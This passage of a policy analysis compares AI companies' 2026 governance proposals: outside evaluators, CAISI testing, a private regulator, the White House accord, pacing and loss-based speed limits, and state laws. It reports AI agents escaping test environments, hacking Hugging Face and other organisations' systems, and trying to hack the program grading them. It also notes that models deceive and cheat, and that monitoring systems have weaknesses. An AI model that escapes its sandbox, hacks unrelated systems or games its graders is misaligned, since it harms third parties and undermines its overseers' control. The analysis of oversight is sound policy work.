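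SB 53 also sets a general deadline of fifteen days, but New York's RAISE Act, which Anthropic supported, allows only 72 hours. Fifteen days seems long for stolen weights, since a thief could copy them many times in that period.

Anthropic's definition might also miss a serious incident that has already happened. In 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and data, according to Forkast. A break-in like that might not count if nobody got hurt, no weights were stolen and the models hadn't deceived their developer.

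### Evaluators and how to stop companies shopping for them

Anthropic doesn't think self-assessment is enough. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review saying whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. The developer could stop the evaluator from revealing trade secrets, but not from describing how the company had treated it or criticising the report.

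If developers choose their own evaluators, they can avoid firms known for asking difficult questions, and evaluators learn that lenient reviews win contracts. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators so that none depended on a single client.

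*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares policy statements from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds that Anthropic gives the most detail on keeping assessors independent. But Anthropic presents ratings and random assignment as things that agencies could do, so a legislature might easily make evaluation compulsory without these safeguards. Random assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from, and Anthropic admits that a mature field doesn't exist yet. Ideally, it says, a government agency would be able to do the evaluator's job itself.

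### How the government could block a model

On blocking, Anthropic gives legislators a set of options and leaves the choice to them. The main one is an agency that reviews the published documents and can act if it finds one of four violations:

1. The developer hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
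4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models that people are already using.

Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to sue to get any of these remedies, though a court could issue temporary orders if a catastrophe were imminent. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could quickly challenge its decisions in court. Amodei wants these protections because an agency that can block a product might use that power to reward political friends and punish enemies.

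The most important limit is that the agency couldn't act on its own view of the risk. Suppose the NSA's classified tests show that the large lab's new model can disable power stations, but the independent evaluator, who hasn't seen those results, judges the risk acceptable. If the lab has filed its paperwork and cooperated fully, the agency has no grounds to act. Letting a government body serve as the evaluator would solve this, but it would remove much of the protection against an agency that abuses its power.

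Amodei models the framework on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. The framework is looser than that, because developers don't have to wait for the evaluator before releasing a model. The large lab could publish a risk report in January, release a stronger model in March with a system card it wrote itself, and get the evaluator's verdict in August. If the verdict was bad, the agency would have to try to withdraw a product that people had been using for five months. If the lab had made the weights free to download, as Meta does with some models, a court order would come too late to have much effect.

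### Preparing for attacks

The second half of the framework aims to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. It matters most for the invented biology company, because the measures would work no matter whose model an attacker used. For example, Anthropic would require companies that make DNA to order and manufacturers of benchtop DNA-making machines to screen requested sequences and check who is asking for dangerous ones. An attacker might then get instructions for a virus from the model but fail to get the DNA.

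Anthropic also wants surveillance systems that can detect any pathogen, including new ones. Under its proposal, governments would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, support cleaner air in hospitals, schools and transit hubs, and fund more research on antivirals that work against many viruses. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they would be worth taking even if Anthropic were wrong about AI.

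Mythos Preview showed that AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them, and the cyber proposals address this problem. Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency (in the United States, the depleted CISA) funded to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as it does now, each in under seven days. Government would also pay for engineers to help water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals install fixes, and operators of critical infrastructure would have binding schedules for installing them. A reserve of slow-to-manufacture control equipment would let power grid and water system operators replace what an attack had destroyed.

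Anthropic doesn't estimate the cost. Most of it would fall on taxpayers, infrastructure operators and DNA companies, and some of the money would probably buy AI security tools like those Anthropic sells. The company proposes much less on loss of control and automated research. It mentions systems for detecting and shutting down AI that has escaped its developer, and says the whole subject needs more work.

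### OpenAI's plan for compulsory tests

In its June plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI writes that CAISI's role should be to evaluate models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". Pielemeier and colleagues report that OpenAI wants to build up CAISI as the government's main testing body, but they say it doesn't address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. They missed OpenAI's answer because they relied on its general policy agenda and a July essay, not the June plan.

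Under that plan, Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, specialist staff and access to secure computers for classified work. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. They would publish its findings and their responses, then decide for themselves whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it was short of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

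OpenAI's plan would have the government review every top model before public release, but without the power to reject any. Anthropic's plan would give the government that power, though it might not be used until months after release. A legislator could require review before release and also let the government reject a model, a combination neither company has proposed.

Khan thinks the worst part of OpenAI's design is its deadline rule, which would automatically permit a model's release if CAISI runs late. The busier CAISI gets, the more models would be released unexamined. A draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year, but most of that would have to be spent on experts, and AI companies can easily outbid CAISI for them. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatically permitting release. OpenAI's worry is also reasonable, because without a deadline an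 underfunded agency could hold up a harmless model for months.

OpenAI also disagrees with the White House about which agency should be in charge. Trump's order relies on the NSA, but OpenAI wants a civilian agency. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane praised CAISI's sophisticated testing and said OpenAI and Anthropic already have a close relationship with it. Civilian testing would be easier for the public to follow, and it would also put OpenAI under an agency it knows well.

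On 9 September OpenAI went further and asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the rules should cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues an objective in ways its makers didn't intend. They would also have to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. Lehane also supported international standards for when to slow or stop development. But the post refers Congress back to the June plan, which wouldn't give CAISI a veto.

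*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a compulsory alignment test before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress. But Lehane's post describes a test that OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before wider use inside the company. He doesn't ask Congress to impose it on everyone.

OpenAI has changed its position considerably. In March 2025 it wanted companies to submit models for review voluntarily in return for protection from liability and from state rules on frontier models (Insurance Journal, 2025). By June 2026 it was asking for compulsory reviews and opposing blanket protection from liability, though it still wanted federal law to replace state laws on the same risks.

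### Google's private regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that a private body, a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), do most of the regulating. Pielemeier and colleagues call it the Federal AI Regulation Organization, but it wouldn't be a federal agency. AI companies would fund it, industry representatives and independent directors would sit on its board, and a government department would supervise it. Google bases the idea partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A FARO could pay the salaries that AI experts command, which CAISI can't.

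At first the FARO would have little to enforce. Each lab would write its own safety framework, and before releasing a materially new model it would attest that it had followed that framework and applied appropriate testing standards. An auditor would check once a year whether the lab had done what it promised, so a lab with an undemanding framework could pass every time. The lab could also respond to the auditor's findings before the report became final. Only the FARO would receive the report, whereas Anthropic's plan would make the evaluator's criticism public.

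It's unclear whether a lab could refuse an audit. Google compares the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules, but in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), describes the audits as "voluntary". Google wants audits to become tougher once the FARO has agreed on technical standards and can check the models against them.

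Google's plan has one clear advantage over Anthropic's in that it would eventually cover the biology company. It would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would cover the large lab but not the start-up or the biology company. A test based on what a model can do would then replace that threshold, covering models that give expert-level help with biological weapons or meaningfully assist cyberattacks. Because Google sets no minimum for revenue or spending, the rules would apply to the biology company as soon as the test was ready.

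### Meta and Microsoft

Meta opposes any review of models before release. In *The Future is for Everyone*, the company's August 2026 statement of its views, Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a "balance of power" in which everyone has superintelligence, so no company or government can use it to dominate the rest. By this reasoning, a government with the power to hold back models is a danger. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Zuckerberg also thinks the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month.

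Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Officials could learn about a new ability earlier than under OpenAI's plan. But a partly trained model may lack abilities that appear later and won't have its final safeguards, so officials would learn less about the model the public will get. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta doesn't mention outside audits. Its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Those directors are a weak check on Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's shareholder votes.

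Platformer objects that Meta has turned safety into a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. The objection seems right about loss of control, because an AI system that its developer can't control doesn't become safer when more people have a copy. Meta's argument is stronger on abuse of power, which Amodei also worries about.

Microsoft made the oldest and strictest of these proposals in 2023, when it called for a new regulator to license the most capable models before deployment, as well as the data centres that train them. Companies would have notified the government before large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure would have had "safety brakes" to disconnect an AI system that misbehaved. Licensing would have been closer to FAA regulation than anything Anthropic now suggests, since companies would have needed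 permission before deploying a model.

It's hard to tell whether Microsoft still supports licensing. Pielemeier and colleagues base most of their account of its position on the 2023 document. In the more recent statement they cite, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticises the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". A company could make that complaint about unclear rules whether or not it still supported licensing. Microsoft's testing agreement with CAISI doesn't settle the question either, because it is voluntary.

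### Do the companies ask for rules that only they can meet?

Critics of all these plans often say that each company proposes rules it already follows and smaller rivals can't afford. Axios expected Anthropic to be accused of locking in its dominance, and Stanciuc similarly argued that a rich company can easily do what OpenAI proposes.

The companies already do much of what their proposals would require. Anthropic has had a voluntary policy on extreme risks since 2023. When SB 53 required it to publish a compliance framework, it wrote that much of the document reflected practices it had followed for years. Its outside evaluators already include CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR. OpenAI has let CAISI test its models since 2024. Google writes that most frontier labs already have the kind of safety framework a FARO would ask them to follow.

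It isn't necessarily bad for companies to propose rules that match what they already do. A lab that has tried a practice knows whether it works, and a law would stop the lab from dropping the practice when it became inconvenient. Existing practice is also a sensible minimum for competitors that do less. Such proposals are more open to criticism if they leave out rules that would help the public but would require the companies to change.

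The second half is mostly wrong for small companies. Anthropic's financial tests exempt them, and OpenAI says its rules shouldn't apply to start-ups. The burden falls on companies just big enough to qualify. If reports, evaluators and security tests cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in AI revenue would spend 4% of it on complying, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. The hypothetical start-up would spend half its revenue, although that is only a little over 1% of its research budget. These costs are unwelcome but probably wouldn't drive anyone out of business.

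Khan compares OpenAI's requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier. How much that matters depends on where Congress puts the threshold and who pays for compliance, and OpenAI specifies neither. Amodei says that when Anthropic committed itself to fixed lists of safety requirements, it found that rules of little value could take up most of the compliance work (he thinks 95% is realistic) while serious risks went unlisted. A company can rewrite its own policy when that happens, but not a law, and a newcomer has fewer people to spare for pointless work.

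Some of the proposals would clearly burden the companies that made them. For Anthropic, the biggest burden is the proposed power to restrict a model. Its models have been among the most capable, so it would be one of the first companies at risk of a restriction. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue, and obeying the federal rules wouldn't protect the company from lawsuits under state law. Anthropic also opposes replacing state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own plan, so it may have to comply with both state and federal rules.

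But the limits on the agency would also protect Anthropic. Two days after the framework came out, the administration issued its directive restricting access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under Anthropic's proposed rules, an agency couldn't have imposed such a restriction without a listed violation, and perhaps not without going to court, though the administration could still have used other laws. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, so it would benefit greatly from even-handed treatment and quick access to judges.

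Of the rules OpenAI has requested, the duty to tell organisations that its models have broken into their systems would burden it most, because its models had already broken into Hugging Face's. OpenAI wouldn't have asked for this rule if it only wanted rules it could meet without effort. But the rule is fairly easy to follow when a break-in is public, and Forkast thinks the incident pushed OpenAI towards regulation.

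Google and Meta have offered less. Google would help pay for the FARO and might eventually have to pass technical audits, but in the first stage it would mostly attest to its own policies. Meta would have to share unfinished models, which contain valuable secrets, but its plan gives officials no power to act if they object to what they see. The charge fits Google's first stage best and Anthropic's plan least, because Anthropic's plan includes a power to block models and lets evaluators publish criticism.

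### Would a regulator serve the companies?

Another objection is that even well-designed rules will fail if companies come to control whoever enforces them. The April 2025 paper on private governance raises this objection to a central AI regulator, which would depend on the industry for expertise.

The paper instead proposes that government license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by others misusing their models. Government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations. Competing certifiers could improve their standards faster than a single agency could, and a company that captured one certifier wouldn't control the whole system.

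Anthropic's worry about evaluator shopping is a good reply to this. If developers choose their certifier, a lenient certifier will attract customers, and losing a licence is a more distant threat than losing business today. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that government authorises and inspects. But Anthropic's framework wouldn't give developers any protection from liability in exchange for following the rules, which is the central bargain of the April 2025 proposal.

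Lehane replies that the labs already largely write their own rules for managing catastrophic risks, so public standards and independent checks would take some power away from them. This is a persuasive argument for doing something, but it doesn't show that CAISI would resist the companies. OpenAI's plan makes such resistance less likely, because CAISI would develop its tests with the labs.

Khan thinks those tests matter more than the wording of the law. For example, there is no agreed way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop a measure with help and data from developers. If the resulting test is too easy, every model will pass, however strict the law looks. CAISI would also have to recruit people from the companies it tests, and OpenAI proposes no rules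 on conflicts of interest or on how soon those recruits could return to the companies.

Private assessors may not be necessary either. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government staff could examine their models directly. Government staff might be able to start sooner than a new industry of certified assessors, and they wouldn't depend on the labs for fees. Industry experts would still have to help, but CAISI could publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and make the final decision on what each test includes.

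Under Anthropic's plan, the agency can't act on its own judgement, which makes it harder for a president to use it to punish a company and gives companies less reason to capture it. Companies would gain more from capturing the evaluators, because a favourable review would leave the agency with no grounds to block a model. Protection against capture therefore depends heavily on ratings, random assignment and pooled funding, which are among the measures the plan leaves optional.

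## The call to slow frontier AI and the White House accord of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, partly because he feared that recursive self-improvement had begun and would make models more capable faster than people could learn to control them. On 17 September Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House that calls for audits but does not limit the pace of AI development.

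### How much of the research AI does

The 26% figure, which came from a company's own report, soon appeared in advice to governments. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on 28 September. The paper uses the figure as its main number, contrasts it with 1% five months earlier, and warns heads of government that years of AI progress might soon take months or less. Its authors include computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

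That report is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese technology site explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-building tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of it was automated.

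The grades come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, which seems to be what Anthropic means by "leads". None of the work reached AL5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

As with the Economic Index, Claude is assessing its own use. The figure also measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. For research to go twice as fast, AI would also have to save a lot of time on the work that people still lead.

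Anthropic also published measurements of its oversight of AI agents and of how it divides its computing power between AI development and safety research. In August, one monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second system reviews what agents have already done and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 go to a person. Anthropic cautions that the division of computing power is a poor guide to how much effort goes into safety research, because that research usually needs less computing power.

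Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. This is probably right, but it means governments must either take the companies' word or have someone independent inside them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has come closest to filling that role. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

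METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Estimates from other ways of analysing the data range from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

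METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and research is often messier.

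Outsiders can't check most of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a decent reason, particularly for a company that wants the field to slow down, but the public still can't see most of the evidence for the conclusion.

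METR's access exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it thought. In August, the company's public risk report said its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was technically accurate, but an official who read "not yet" would have thought the company was further from a factor of 2 than its private estimate indicated.

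That line matters because Anthropic uses thresholds as early warnings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it thought Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Among other problems, that report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

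### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is the acceleration of AI progress, which Amodei dates to roughly the summer of 2026. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

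Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. Current models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could now use an extra year or two to learn why and fix it. Companies would keep training models during that time but take longer to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm it.

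The essay sets out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would work inside each frontier lab with access like an employee's. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to slow down their products may break antitrust law, so this step needs help from governments.
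3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed only to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies. By then, METR's staff had been inside the company for a month, so the pledge extended something Anthropic was already trying.

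The third step is the hardest, and Amodei ranks its parts by difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison is weak because a training run is much easier to hide than missile silos, which inspectors could count by satellite.

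In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House had just taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

Amodei's rivals were friendlier. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards, and said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Musk also agreed that development should slow. But agreeing to slow down doesn't settle how much to slow, how to measure it, or what happens to a company that doesn't comply. Altman's promise covers Amodei's first step, the only one a company can take alone, but that step doesn't slow development by itself.

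OpenAI has given some outsiders access, but only briefly, whereas Altman had endorsed ongoing access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents and had found new weaknesses.

### Should the leading company set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the offering. In Karpf's view, each of the three steps benefits Anthropic, and the company can revise any step that becomes inconvenient.

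Karpf also criticizes the use of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. The law requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would work beside people who have the same skills but earn several times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf expects the result to look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

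The best reply is METR's record of disagreeing publicly with Anthropic over the February report, the early warning threshold and how close the speed-up was to twofold. An evaluator hoping for jobs at the company could easily have avoided each of these disagreements. Amodei also wants governments to make evaluators compulsory, so he and Karpf are closer on this than Karpf's article suggests.

But the reply doesn't answer Gyges. Two and a half people can't watch a company whose agents make over a billion decisions a month, and Anthropic both let them in and decided what they could publish.

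Whether pacing favours Anthropic depends on the design. If every lab had to slow its rate of improvement by the same proportion, the leader would stay ahead. Rivals could catch up if each lab instead had to stop at the same level of capability until it met a safety standard, because the leader would reach that level first. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds more like the first design. A government could choose the second, which is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to write the rule.

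### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has its own regulatory proposals, wasn't among them. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so the accord's title doesn't restrict it to some future, smarter kind of AI.

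The text is about a page long and describes four layers of control. Each resembles an earlier proposal from a company, which was usually stronger.

| Layer of the accord | Closest company proposal | What the accord leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems | OpenAI's September request that labs monitor models for misaligned behaviour | OpenAI's duty to notify anyone whose systems a model has broken into |
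| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that the company fixes problems | Google's plan for labs to attest that they follow their own safety frameworks | Google's private regulator, working under a government department |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Anthropic's outside evaluators | Anthropic's published verdicts, and an agency that could act on them |
| An independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports | Meta's independent directors, who would approve the safety criteria for releases | Meta's offer to give officials partly trained models |

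The accord is broader than OpenAI's June plan in one respect. Its first layer applies while a company trains a model, whereas OpenAI's plan has the government test models shortly before public release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have caused some of their worst trouble during training, or at least well before customers saw them. Anthropic alone has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

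The board committee might also do some good. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who heard directly from the safety team could have asked why executives dismissed the warnings.

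The accord's main omission is government oversight. Auditors report to the board, and no official has to see the reports, test a model or approve a release. The third layer requires an outside auditor but not the employee-like access that Amodei wanted, so his later description of the accord as advocating "similar steps" is generous. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which covers half of Amodei's second step, but the accord doesn't include the other half, limits on the rate of progress.

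The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". If Meta ignored its auditor, any objection would have to come from a committee of Meta's own board. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But opponents reportedly blocked a Senate bill for mandatory reviews of AI models the same day, and Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

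The participants disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic had asked in June for compulsory testing and a power to block releases, but the accord included neither. Anthropic probably gave up little by signing, since it already had internal monitoring and outside evaluators. The accord may change more at companies that had no such monitoring or evaluators, but only if their boards take it seriously.

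### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI research from becoming a complete loop of self-improvement, and would govern the pace of frontier development more generally. The risk assessments, tests and audits continue the framework that Anthropic published in June. The speed limits are the larger change, because the June framework regulated the safety of model releases but did not limit how quickly a company builds its next model.

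Amodei still rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the essay, he supports three bills on chip exports to hold China back. He also wants any federal law to mainly set minimum standards that states can build on, and to leave companies open to lawsuits, as the June framework would.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about the states and the lawsuits but disputes the strategy behind the essay. Amodei thinks a leading company can move its rivals towards safer habits, for example by winning over recruits who care about safety. Mowshowitz replies that staying in the lead also pushes everyone else to go faster, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that this would work to some extent, but less powerfully. They therefore disagree about how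 much Anthropic's lead improves safety and how much it speeds up development, and neither has measured these effects.

Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following such a law. Embedded evaluators have started work, and the company plans to bring in several organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It has also published its figures on automated research. These steps make Anthropic easier to monitor without slowing it down. Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026) contrasted METR's finding that the company was speeding up with its chief executive's calls to slow down. Anthropic argues that its numbers would change if the industry coordinated. A company that slowed alone would lose ground to rivals, and perhaps influence too, but every other lab could make the same argument.

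### OpenAI's speed limits

OpenAI was planning its own campaign for "speed limits". VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* on 1 November that the company would release a batch of policy proposals right after the midterm elections on 3 November. Lehane's team had been stockpiling the proposals since August, and they included mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. OpenAI also planned to push more aggressively in Congress during the session that opened on 9 November.

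The timing was openly political. VandeHei and Allen expected Democrats to win the House and be tougher on AI companies, and OpenAI was also considering the 2028 presidential candidates. Lehane described the choice as either chasing the moment or trying to "inform the moment via the power of ideas". OpenAI put the speed limits in the same batch as proposals to help workers through disruption and a plan to rename data centres "AI compute campuses". This is advocacy, which doesn't make the speed limits a bad idea, but OpenAI wasn't treating them purely as an emergency if it held them back from August until after the election.

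At that stage, "speed limits" was mostly a slogan about keeping people in control. Later in November, Pachocki made the idea more concrete by publishing a record of OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 and suggesting that labs use it to set common limits. Labs rarely share such data, but on 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

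Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. Researchers often express the same result as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss, or 8 in this example. Lower numbers mean better prediction, and loss is a good guide to how strong a model will be after pretraining.

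Under Pachocki's proposal, each lab would commit not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Every lab would stop at the same loss, so the limit would bind the leader first. Labs could adopt it individually, which may avoid some of the antitrust trouble that a joint agreement would cause.

Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of the improvement from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A lab could stay within the limit for a year and still produce a model that is much better at hacking. Loss also depends on which text a lab tests on and how it splits that text into tokens, so two labs could report the same loss for models of different strength.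 A regulator would need a common test and somebody inside each company to run it.

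## State AI laws and election spending in the United States

The White House accord is voluntary, and Congress spent 2026 discussing drafts, so the binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at the largest developers. The companies lobbied on these laws, and some changed their positions substantially between 2024 and 2026. Meanwhile, AI company leaders and investors began spending tens of millions of dollars on elections, partly to influence whether the state laws survive.

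### SB 1047 and the letters of 2024

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. It split the industry. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), just about everyone in Silicon Valley had a position on it.

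Anthropic's position was "support if amended". In a July 2024 letter to Wiener, it asked him to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to sharply limit the state's power to punish a developer before harm occurred. Under its proposal, companies would write their own safety plans, and courts would consider the quality of those plans if a catastrophe followed.

Legislators adopted much of this change in August. They removed the agency from the bill, narrowed what the attorney general could do before a disaster, and required "reasonable care" from developers instead of "reasonable assurance". Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain.

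OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. It argued in a letter that the rules could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that Congress should regulate the national security risks of AI. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision in the letter. Meta objected more specifically that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, because they can't control what other people do with a model once it's downloaded.

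Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

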